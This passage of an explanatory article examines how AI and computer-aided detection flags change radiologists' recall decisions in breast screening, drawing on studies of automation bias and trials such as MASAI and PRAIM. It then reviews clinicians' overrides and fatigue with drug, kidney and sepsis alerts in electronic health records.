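The earlier rise in recalls does not appear in the 2015 data. The small difference in recall rates could be due to chance, as could the difference in sensitivity across all radiologists. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD, as we would expect if they relied on the absence of marks. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this finding because it comes from a subgroup. Clinics may also have used CAD for women whose images were harder to read.

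### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers made the comparison. If a radiologist records a decision, looks at the marks and then follows the FDA's rule, the second decision can only add recalls and detected cancers. This method can't measure how many cancers radiologists miss because they trust the software when it marks nothing. It may also exaggerate the benefit, because radiologists who know they will see the marks may take less care over the first look. Comparing a clinic before and after it installs CAD includes all the ways radiologists use the software, but also the effects of any other change in the clinic, its staff or its patients.

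Levman (2013) argues in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that before-and-after studies understate CAD's benefit. Suppose a clinic detects 800 cancers a year, and another 200 come to light after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 80%. It then installs CAD and detects 100 more cancers that would have gone unnoticed until the next screen. Measured sensitivity rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. The clinic had been missing those 100 cancers before CAD, but it counted the women as healthy because nobody diagnosed them within the year. Its true sensitivity before CAD was 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%.

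The argument is sound, and Levman recommends counting the cancers detected in the first year instead. But CAD doesn't look much better by that kind of measure in the large studies. The seven facilities in Fenton and colleagues' study detected 4.15 cancers per thousand mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after it, and the rate in the 2015 study was 4.1 with or without CAD. If CAD had been finding many cancers a screening round early, these rates should have risen, at least at first.

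The kind of cancer detected did change. At the seven facilities, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, rose by 34%, while detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%. Levman sees this as a welcome shift towards earlier disease. We would also expect this pattern from software that spots calcium specks better than masses, and some of these early growths never become dangerous. With so few cancers detected after the facilities adopted CAD, neither the rise nor the fall was statistically significant on its own, although Lehman and colleagues also found more carcinoma in situ with CAD.

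Some studies tested whether CAD could replace a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised British trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. This comparison can't show how CAD's marks changed the first reader's threshold for recall.

Radiologists may also have changed how they used CAD. The 2007 study covers the first years after approval, when the marks were new and most images were on film, while the 2015 study covers 2003 to 2009. An early rise in recalls would fade if radiologists learned to discount weak marks, developed alert fatigue, or both. Lehman and colleagues got the same results when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so a short learning period didn't explain the lack of benefit. But they didn't follow the same radiologists from their first use of CAD through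 years of experience, and the software and images improved over the same period.

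## How do radiologists' recall decisions change with current AI?

Current mammography software is trained on large collections of images with known outcomes, and it usually gives a score as well as marking spots on the image. A radiologist may see "35 out of 100" beside a marked spot, or see a risk rating for the whole examination before opening the images. Either number can be a reason for or against recalling the woman.

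### When the AI gives wrong advice

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the British screening programme judge 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read the cases without help and then, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked every region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases the software got wrong: 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women whose images it marked. The rest were 26 cancers it marked correctly and six healthy women whose images it did not mark.

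The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% for cancers that the AI missed, while their median specificity rose from 21% to 39% for healthy women it wrongly flagged. The rise is surprising because readers who followed the false flags would have recalled more healthy women.

Both changes mean fewer recalls. Without AI, the medians correspond to a reader who recalls 10 of the 14 cancers and 11 of the 14 healthy women. With AI, they correspond to between five and six cancers and between eight and nine healthy women. Recalls among these 28 cases therefore fall from 21 to about 14, and the criterion c rises from about −0.7 to 0. (In both rounds the readers recalled a larger share of the healthy women than of the cancers, presumably because images that mislead the software often mislead people too.)

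AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of the healthy women. The software put three marks on her images, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the 10 readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used software from the same company and counted an examination as flagged only if it scored at least 40, the level that matched an average radiologist's specificity. A score of 35 falls below that threshold.

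All 10 readers used the AI in the second round, so anything else that made them more reluctant to recall women after six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. The eye tracking is some evidence against a general change, because the researchers, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, say the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. But the changes were small. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47.

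The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, and the software flagged 65% of the women with cancer and 70% of the healthy women, so its advice was worthless in this test. Only six of the 20 cases it cleared were free of cancer, compared with well over 99% in ordinary screening. The readers trusted a clear result about as much as would make sense in a clinic, much as readers of older CAD had done when researchers gave them unusually many cases that it had missed. The fall of 32 percentage points shows how strongly a clear result can influence an experienced reader, but it doesn't measure how many cancers radiologists miss in practice because of AI.

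A study of brain scans found the effect of false flags that the mammogram study did not. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries, on 20 scans. Half the scans had at least one false flag, and the rest had only correct ones. Each radiologist judged every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had AI for one set of scans but not the other, so a general change over time is a less likely explanation than in the mammogram study.

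Three of the radiologists were residents with little experience of brain scans, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. Each group made 30 judgments about arteries that the AI had wrongly flagged.

| Out of 30 judgments | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Certain there was no aneurysm, with AI | 7 | 14 | 19 |
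| Recommended a further scan, without AI | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Recommended a further scan, with AI | 22 | 12 | 9 |

The residents' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3% (p = 0.002), and their recommendations for further scans more than doubled (p = 0.005). The changes in the other two groups were not significant. Each group had only three people, so one unusual reader could change that group's results a lot, but the effect on the residents was large.

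The residents may have been right to follow the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this could be due to chance. A reader who misses almost a third of aneurysms has good reason to take a flag seriously. The researchers had also encouraged this by first showing everyone five scans that the AI had flagged correctly.

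An earlier experiment appears to conflict with the idea that experience protects radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with an AI suggesting the category. Wrong suggestions led to worse ratings at every level of experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Al-Bazzaz and colleagues add that less experienced radiologists were more susceptible. A wrong category can be too high or too low, so we can't tell from a fall in accuracy whether recalls would rise or fall.

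### Why readers dismissed some false flags and followed others

Experience explains part of the difference. The false flags in the brain scans were mostly harmless loops in arteries or normal widenings where a small artery branches off. A specialist can recognise these at the marked spot, but a resident may not. The readers in the mammogram study, who were also experienced, dismissed false flags too.

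But the same readers missed many more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. A reader can check a mark in a few seconds because it shows where to look. To check whether the AI has missed a cancer, the reader has to search the whole breast, and knowing what a cancer looks like doesn't help in an area they barely look at. Every brain scan had at least one flag, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether their specialists would also have relied too much on the absence of flags.

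An experiment with a more typical AI shows how its marks redirect radiologists' attention. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4), but their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5%, down from 11.1%). Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and their specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%. Neither increase was statistically significant, but a measure of how well they distinguished cancer from non-cancer across all cut-offs improved clearly.

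In the pooled readings, d′ (how well the radiologists distinguished cancer from non-cancer) rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 with AI, while c (their threshold for recall) changed little, from 0.16 to 0.11. These radiologists mostly became better at detecting cancer rather than simply recalling more women. Searching less of the breast is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but a cancer it misses is probably in the part that gets less attention.

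Visible scores could also explain why some false flags lowered recalls. Gommers suggests in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores reassured the radiologists, while high scores led them to look again more carefully. The aneurysm software outlined suspected aneurysms without scoring them, so it couldn't reassure radiologists with a low score.

The order in which readers see the AI's outlines and the original images may matter too. Kim and colleagues had the readers in their study examine the outlines first, so the readers had no judgment of their own to defend. Two of the radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it, which fits the idea that rejecting a flag carries an extra penalty.

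Finally, the readers had reasons to trust the software when it marked nothing. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study worried little about misses because they assumed the makers had tuned the software for high sensitivity. Their trust is justified if the software really is tuned that way. The mammography software marked anything that scored 10 or more, so in normal use an unmarked breast would be very reassuring.

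These explanations are all plausible, but none of the studies tested one separately from the others. To test the effect of scores, for example, researchers could show one group of radiologists a false mark with a score of 35 and another group the same mark without a score.

### Sorting changes the base rate

AI can also affect recalls before a radiologist opens an image, by sorting the day's examinations into separate lists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes software that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. In earlier studies, women with a score of 10 accounted for 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers and 45% of interval cancers.

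Suppose that among 10,000 women, screening would detect 50 cancers and another 18 would appear before the next round. If the software puts 87% of the first kind and 45% of the second in the top tenth, the piles look like this:

| | Women | Cancers | Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 10,000 | 68 | 0.68% | 1.5 |
| Top score | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | 0.18 |
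| All other scores | 9,000 | 16 | 0.18% | 5.6 |

The last column assumes that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, roughly the ratio implied by the American screening figures. A careful radiologist should require about 30 times as much evidence in the low-risk group as in the high-risk group, although p* is the same for both. The difference is smaller if the radiologist and the software rely on the same features, because the score then already includes part of what the radiologist sees. A newer version of the software sorts more sharply, placing 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in the top group instead of 87.1%, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

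People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. It can arise in two ways. Someone who expects to find almost nothing may require stronger evidence before calling anything suspicious, as recommended in the table. This higher criterion causes more misses but fewer false alarms, and it leaves discrimination unchanged. The person may also stop searching sooner and never see the target, which saves time but lowers discrimination.

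Screening programmes sorted mammograms by suspicion before AI. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third radiologist or a panel reviews any that either of them flags. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that first readers had a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 97.7%, while the arbitrators who reviewed flagged cases had 91.2% and 52.5%. The study's predictive values imply that about 5.5% of the arbitrators' cases were cancers, close to the rate in the AI's highest-risk group. The arbitrators' decision criterion (c) was about −0.6, compared with 0.8 for the first readers, which means they were more willing to recall. The higher cancer rate may not be the only reason, because the arbitrators knew that someone had already been suspicious, and flagged cases are harder to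 tell apart than ordinary ones.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied a much more extreme change in the base rate. They took 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who developed cancer within two years. Three radiologists repeated the double reading and discussion, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. They didn't know what share of the women had cancer. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the paper's counts.

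| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Repeat without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.22 |
| Repeat with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.63 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously became more willing to recall women. The d′ in the repeat readings was probably low because these radiologists, unlike the original ones, couldn't see earlier images or information about symptoms.

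Even so, the radiologists lowered their threshold for recall much less than the base rate justified. The odds of cancer were roughly 150 times higher than in ordinary screening, so they should have accepted evidence about 150 times weaker. The figures imply that they accepted evidence only about 13 times weaker. They had to work out the base rate for themselves, and they may have been slow to adjust, like the people in the laboratory experiments with unequal payoffs.

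The radiologists then raised their threshold for recall again after seeing the AI's results. The two readers of each examination changed a positive judgment to negative 168 times, and a negative one to positive only six times. The study used an AI cut-off set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so the AI cleared many images that looked suspicious enough to recall in a set where half the women had cancer. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and missed 23 more cancers. If a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, the change did more harm than good in this set, even though discrimination between women with and without cancer improved.

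Most of the changed judgments concerned images that the radiologists had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. They almost never withdrew a rating of 5. This pattern fits radiologists overruling the AI when their own evidence is strong, and is less consistent with their deferring to it at random. But borderline judgments often change between two readings even without AI, and the AI probably disagreed with few of the ratings of 5.

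### Recalls in live screening

Live screening programmes show what happens when cancer occurs at its usual rate and a recall affects a real woman. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) gives more weight to randomised evidence that AI improves detection than to evidence that wrong AI advice misleads doctors. The evidence on wrong advice comes from single studies or weaker designs.

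The main randomised evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The control group had ordinary double reading. In the other group, one radiologist read the examinations with AI scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores throughout. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on the AI's marks, but only after reading the images without them. They were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

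The table compares this trial with two programmes, PRAIM in Germany and a Spanish one described in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. Neither programme assigned women to AI at random, but the PRAIM figures are adjusted for differences between the groups.

| | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers detected per 1,000 | PPV of recall | Interval cancers per 1,000 |
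|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, without AI | 19.4 | 5.0 | 25.5% | 1.76 |
| MASAI, with AI | 20.9 | 6.4 | 30.5% | 1.55 |
| PRAIM, without AI | 38.3 | 5.7 | 14.9% | – |
| PRAIM, with AI | 37.4 | 6.7 | 17.9% | – |
| Spain, without AI | 54 | 5.8 | 10.6% | – |
| Spain, with AI | 61 | 9.0 | 14.6% | – |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group in the MASAI trial had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers than the control group. The rise in recalls could be due to chance (p = 0.084), but the rise in detection is unlikely to be (p = 0.002). A greater willingness to recall can't alone explain the extra cancers, because finding 76 more by recalling more doubtful cases would have meant well over 200 more false alarms, and there were only seven more.

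*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a final sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that the whole screening process discriminated better with AI (d′ of about 3.0, compared with 2.8 without) and had a slightly lower threshold (c of about 0.66, compared with 0.77). It also used almost half as many readings.

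The interval cancer rates imply about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Screening with AI therefore detected 76 more cancers but had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other additional cancers were probably ones that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screen, or that would never have caused harm. As Levman argued about CAD, measured sensitivity understates the gain when cancers are found a screen earlier.

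These totals reflect more than the radiologists' own thresholds for recall. Software chose which women got a second reader, and one reader usually flags fewer women than two. The researchers also showed radiologists the scores to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare in one group and common in another should recall fewer healthy women from the first and miss fewer cancers in the second. If that worked, the threshold rose in the first group and fell in the second, and the total recall rate could have stayed about the same.

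The radiologists did not follow the AI automatically, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of scores despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues credit the decisions not to recall the others with keeping false alarms low, though some of those women may have had cancers that the radiologists couldn't see.

Radiologists' trust in the AI may have grown during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, detection was 20% higher with AI. Subtracting those results from the final ones shows that, among the roughly 26,000 women screened later, radiologists detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without, and recalled 19.1 and 16.3 women per 1,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing its flags confirmed. But the improvement between the two periods could also be chance, and a larger share of recalls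 found cancer, which greater willingness to recall would not explain by itself.

### A label before the reading and an alert after it

The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) separates two kinds of AI advice more clearly. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist and provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. For the safety net, the radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious, an alert showed the region the AI had flagged and prompted a second look.

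Radiologists see the "normal" tag before the reading, and it can only discourage a recall. The safety net appears after the reading, and only if the radiologist isn't already suspicious, so its only possible effect is to encourage a recall.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077. After further discussion, panels recalled 541 of the women with accepted alerts, and 204 of those recalled had cancer. That is a PPV of about 38%, twice the programme average. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, most of the adjusted gain in detection of 1.0 per 1,000. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from the AI flagging particular cancers, not from a general change in how much evidence radiologists required for recall. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and the 2025 paper has no follow-up data on how many of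 the rejected cases became interval cancers.

The safety net added about two recalls per 1,000 women, but the adjusted recall rate was slightly lower with AI than without. If the adjustment is right, recalls must have fallen among other women. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag makes radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, which would be a useful form of automation bias.

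The raw counts don't show such a fall among women whose examinations were tagged "normal". Panels recalled 1.23% of them in the AI group and 1.08% in the control group, whose readers did not use the AI viewer. However, radiologists chose when to use that viewer, and some used it for examinations tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. Differences in recall habits between sites and between radiologists could easily hide an effect of the tag.

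Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may have led them to search less carefully, but the tagged images were probably also easier to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so nobody knows how long the same images would have taken without a tag.

Of the women in the AI group whose examinations were tagged as low-risk, panels recalled 1,905 and found cancer in 20. That is 94 false alarms for each cancer, so these recalls were worthwhile only if a miss is at least 94 times as bad as a false alarm. By this measure, the radiologists were, if anything, too ready to recall these women. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group and cancer detection still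 16.7% higher. The calculation includes only cancers that screening found, so it leaves out any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

### When only the AI is suspicious

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, gives the most direct evidence of how radiologists weigh an AI's opinion against a colleague's. Two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. The radiologists did not see the AI's result while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If any of the three flagged a woman, a panel of radiologists who could see the AI's findings decided whether to recall her.

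One radiologist with the AI would have detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 6% fewer false alarms, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). In a later analysis, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panels treated the AI's flags very differently from radiologists' flags. The last column below is the recall rate multiplied by the PPV.

| Who flagged the woman | Recalled by the panel | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
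|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels recalled women flagged only by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, although cancer was at least twice as common in the AI-only group. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports the same pattern for invasive cancer, which was found in 13% of women recalled after only the AI flagged them and about 3% of those recalled after only one radiologist did.

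The panels also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When both radiologists had flagged a woman and the AI had not, the panel recalled her more than half the time, with 39 false alarms for each cancer. In the British eye-tracking study, by contrast, an all-clear from the AI led readers to pass cancers they would otherwise have recalled. In Sweden, both radiologists had already flagged the woman before the panel saw the AI's result, which may have made the absence of an AI flag much less persuasive.

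The researchers conclude that radiologists rely less on AI than on each other, and that this reduces the benefit of AI. The high PPV does not prove that the panels set a stricter threshold for AI-only flags, because it describes the average recalled woman and not the most doubtful one. If a few of the cancers flagged only by AI were obvious once pointed out and the rest looked like normal tissue, a panel that used the same threshold for everyone would recall only the obvious ones and have a high PPV. The researchers acknowledge that signs flagged only by AI may be harder for a radiologist to see.

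Outcomes for the women whom the panels did not recall will help settle this. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and more than about 1% of the women sent home after an AI-only flag turn out to have had cancer, recalling all of them would have been better than recalling none. The trial's follow-up of interval cancers can identify some of these cases, but some slow-growing cancers will appear only at a later screen.

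## Do frequent false alerts make clinicians stop responding?

In a hospital, a flag usually interrupts someone's work. For example, when a doctor orders an antibiotic in a patient's electronic record, the software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function. If a rule matches, an alert appears. The doctor can change the order or click past the alert, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list. Hospitals call clicking past an alert an *override*. Other alerts, such as a reminder that a vaccination is due, appear when someone opens a record.

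Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. An override is a poor record of what the doctor did about the problem, though many writers blame alert fatigue. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "will monitor", and a doctor who keeps the drug but orders regular blood tests is still acting on the risk.

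Counts of accepted alerts can also be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert later prescribed the same thing again, so the researchers also counted an alert as overridden if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours.

### Were the doctors right to override?

In most of the studies in the review, pharmacists or doctors checked a sample of overrides against the patient's record and published guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. It was at least 63% for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, so the variation probably reflects differences in the hospitals' alerts and the studies' criteria.

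Some of these doctors were plainly still reading the alerts, because their response depended on what the alert was about. In one intensive-care study in the review, doctors overrode 97% of kidney-related alerts but only 2% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. Reviewers agreed with 87.5% of the kidney-related overrides they judged.

Low PPV doesn't justify every high override rate, though. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that can harm patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78% of them, and reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. If the sample is typical, more than half of the alerts (78% × 71%, or 55%) warranted a change that the doctor didn't make. These alerts were correct far more often than most of the flags discussed so far.

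Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for injuries caused by drugs reported an increase with inappropriate overrides.

### More alerts, fewer accepted

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) asked whether clinicians override alerts because they are overloaded by too many uninformative ones or because they become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. They examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

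The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, about 30% less for each additional reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A repeat was the same reminder sent to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference to acceptance.

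Clinicians may act on a roughly fixed number of reminders per visit, in which case the 30% fall could occur without neglect. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If that number rose to 4.2 and the clinician accepted as many as before, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%). The number accepted might stay the same because clinicians have time for only so many, or because the additional reminders are rarely worth acting on.

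Overriding reminders could also cause the repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder that a test is due, the test is still due at the next visit and the reminder returns. Clinicians who override a lot would then receive more repeats, even if repetition had no influence on them. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

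In the study of kidney-related drug alerts, doctors who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70% on average. Alert frequency may not explain this difference, because a doctor who keeps prescribing the drug will keep triggering the alert. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of override studies that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden.

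### Does the response wear off?

If clinicians tire of an alert after seeing it repeatedly, their acceptance of a new alert should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues could follow six newly introduced reminders for at least six months. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, showed an early peak in acceptance and then a decline, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

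This is evidence against fatigue with a particular alert, but weaker evidence against fatigue with alerts in general. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and may have lost patience with the whole system long before the new reminders arrived. Acceptance of the new reminders would then start low and stay low, but the same would happen if clinicians were responding sensibly to a low PPV.

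The best example of a decline is a study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite. Doctors received alerts to consider patients for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Fatigue may be the reason, although doctors may also have learned which patients were unlikely to qualify. Missing a potential trial participant is also much less serious than missing a drug reaction.

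### How many sepsis alerts for each true case?

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment can save lives, so hospitals have good reason to accept more false sepsis alerts in order to miss fewer cases. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. Sepsis occurred in 12.1% of flagged stays (the PPV), or about one in eight, compared with 5.4% of unflagged stays and 6.6% of all stays. The model's d′ was about 0.5, lower than that of the weaker reviewer in the running example.

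Clinicians had also found most of the flagged cases themselves. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 38 patients for each case in which the alert could have prompted earlier treatment.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, after each had adjusted the model to its own patients. For comparison, the researchers used the threshold that caught 60% of cases at each site. The percentages of flagged patients given below are calculated from their results.

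| | Sensitivity | PPV | Patients flagged | Flagged patients per true case | High scores per correct one, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 33% | 12% | 18% | 8 | – |
| Version 2, Michigan | 60% | 13% | 19% | 8 | 35 |
| Version 2, Oregon | 60% | 26% | 15% | 4 | 26 |
| Version 2, Emory (Atlanta) | 60% | 25% | 8% | 4 | 22 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 60% | 20% | 5% | 5 | 21 |

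The new version is clearly better. At the same sensitivity, the old one had a PPV of only 7% to 14% at these sites. But Michigan's clinicians would hardly notice the improvement from the alerts themselves, since the model would flag about as many patients as before and be right about as often. The gain there is in cases caught. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, and the second excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the model couldn't yet score those patients reliably.)

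The last column counts individual scores instead of patients. For every high score followed by sepsis within 12 hours, 20 to 34 high scores were not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap at another hospital system, where the PPV was 14.5% per hospital stay and about 4% per score.

Suppose a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless bedside check, so the threshold p* is 4.8%. A PPV of 13% to 26% justifies a check the first time the model flags a patient. But the average high score implies only a 3% to 5% risk that sepsis will begin in the next 12 hours, which is at or below the threshold. A nurse could therefore be right to examine the patient after the first alert and to dismiss the fifth. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but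 leave the PPV low.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier tool had raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. The next tool's developers set its threshold to avoid alert fatigue and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, just short of their 80% target.

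### What happens when hospitals switch alerts on

Randomised trials can show what an alert changes, because the software can run the same calculation for every patient and display the result for only some. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, did this with 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms, so doctors often overlook it. The alert appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. Prescribers who agreed or disagreed with it stopped seeing it for 48 hours.

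Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors. False alerts therefore do not explain any weak response by clinicians.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial of sepsis alerts, with about 60,000 patients in five Saudi hospitals. Wards switched from hidden to visible alerts in random order. The alert used a simple rule instead of a trained model, and fired if a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it went to both the nurse and the doctor, who had been trained to respond and were expected to acknowledge it. The sepsis figures in the table come from Critical Care Reviews.

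| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Kidney injury:** fluids by drip, within 24 hours | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Urine test, within 24 hours | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Kidney specialist consulted, within 14 days | 23.9% | 23.8% |
| **Sepsis, patients with an alert:** lactate blood test, within 12 hours | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| Fluids by drip, within 12 hours | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| **Sepsis, all patients:** emergency team called | 4.3% | 4.8% |
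| Moved to intensive care | 5.1% | 6.0% |

In both trials, clinicians ordered more tests and fluids when they could see the alert, but they did not clearly escalate more patients to other people. Kidney consultations stayed the same, and in the sepsis trial the differences in emergency calls and intensive care disappeared after adjustment for changes over time. A blood test takes less evidence to justify than a call to a specialist, so a moderately informative alert could easily lead to the test but not the call. However, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found more specialist consultations with kidney alerts.

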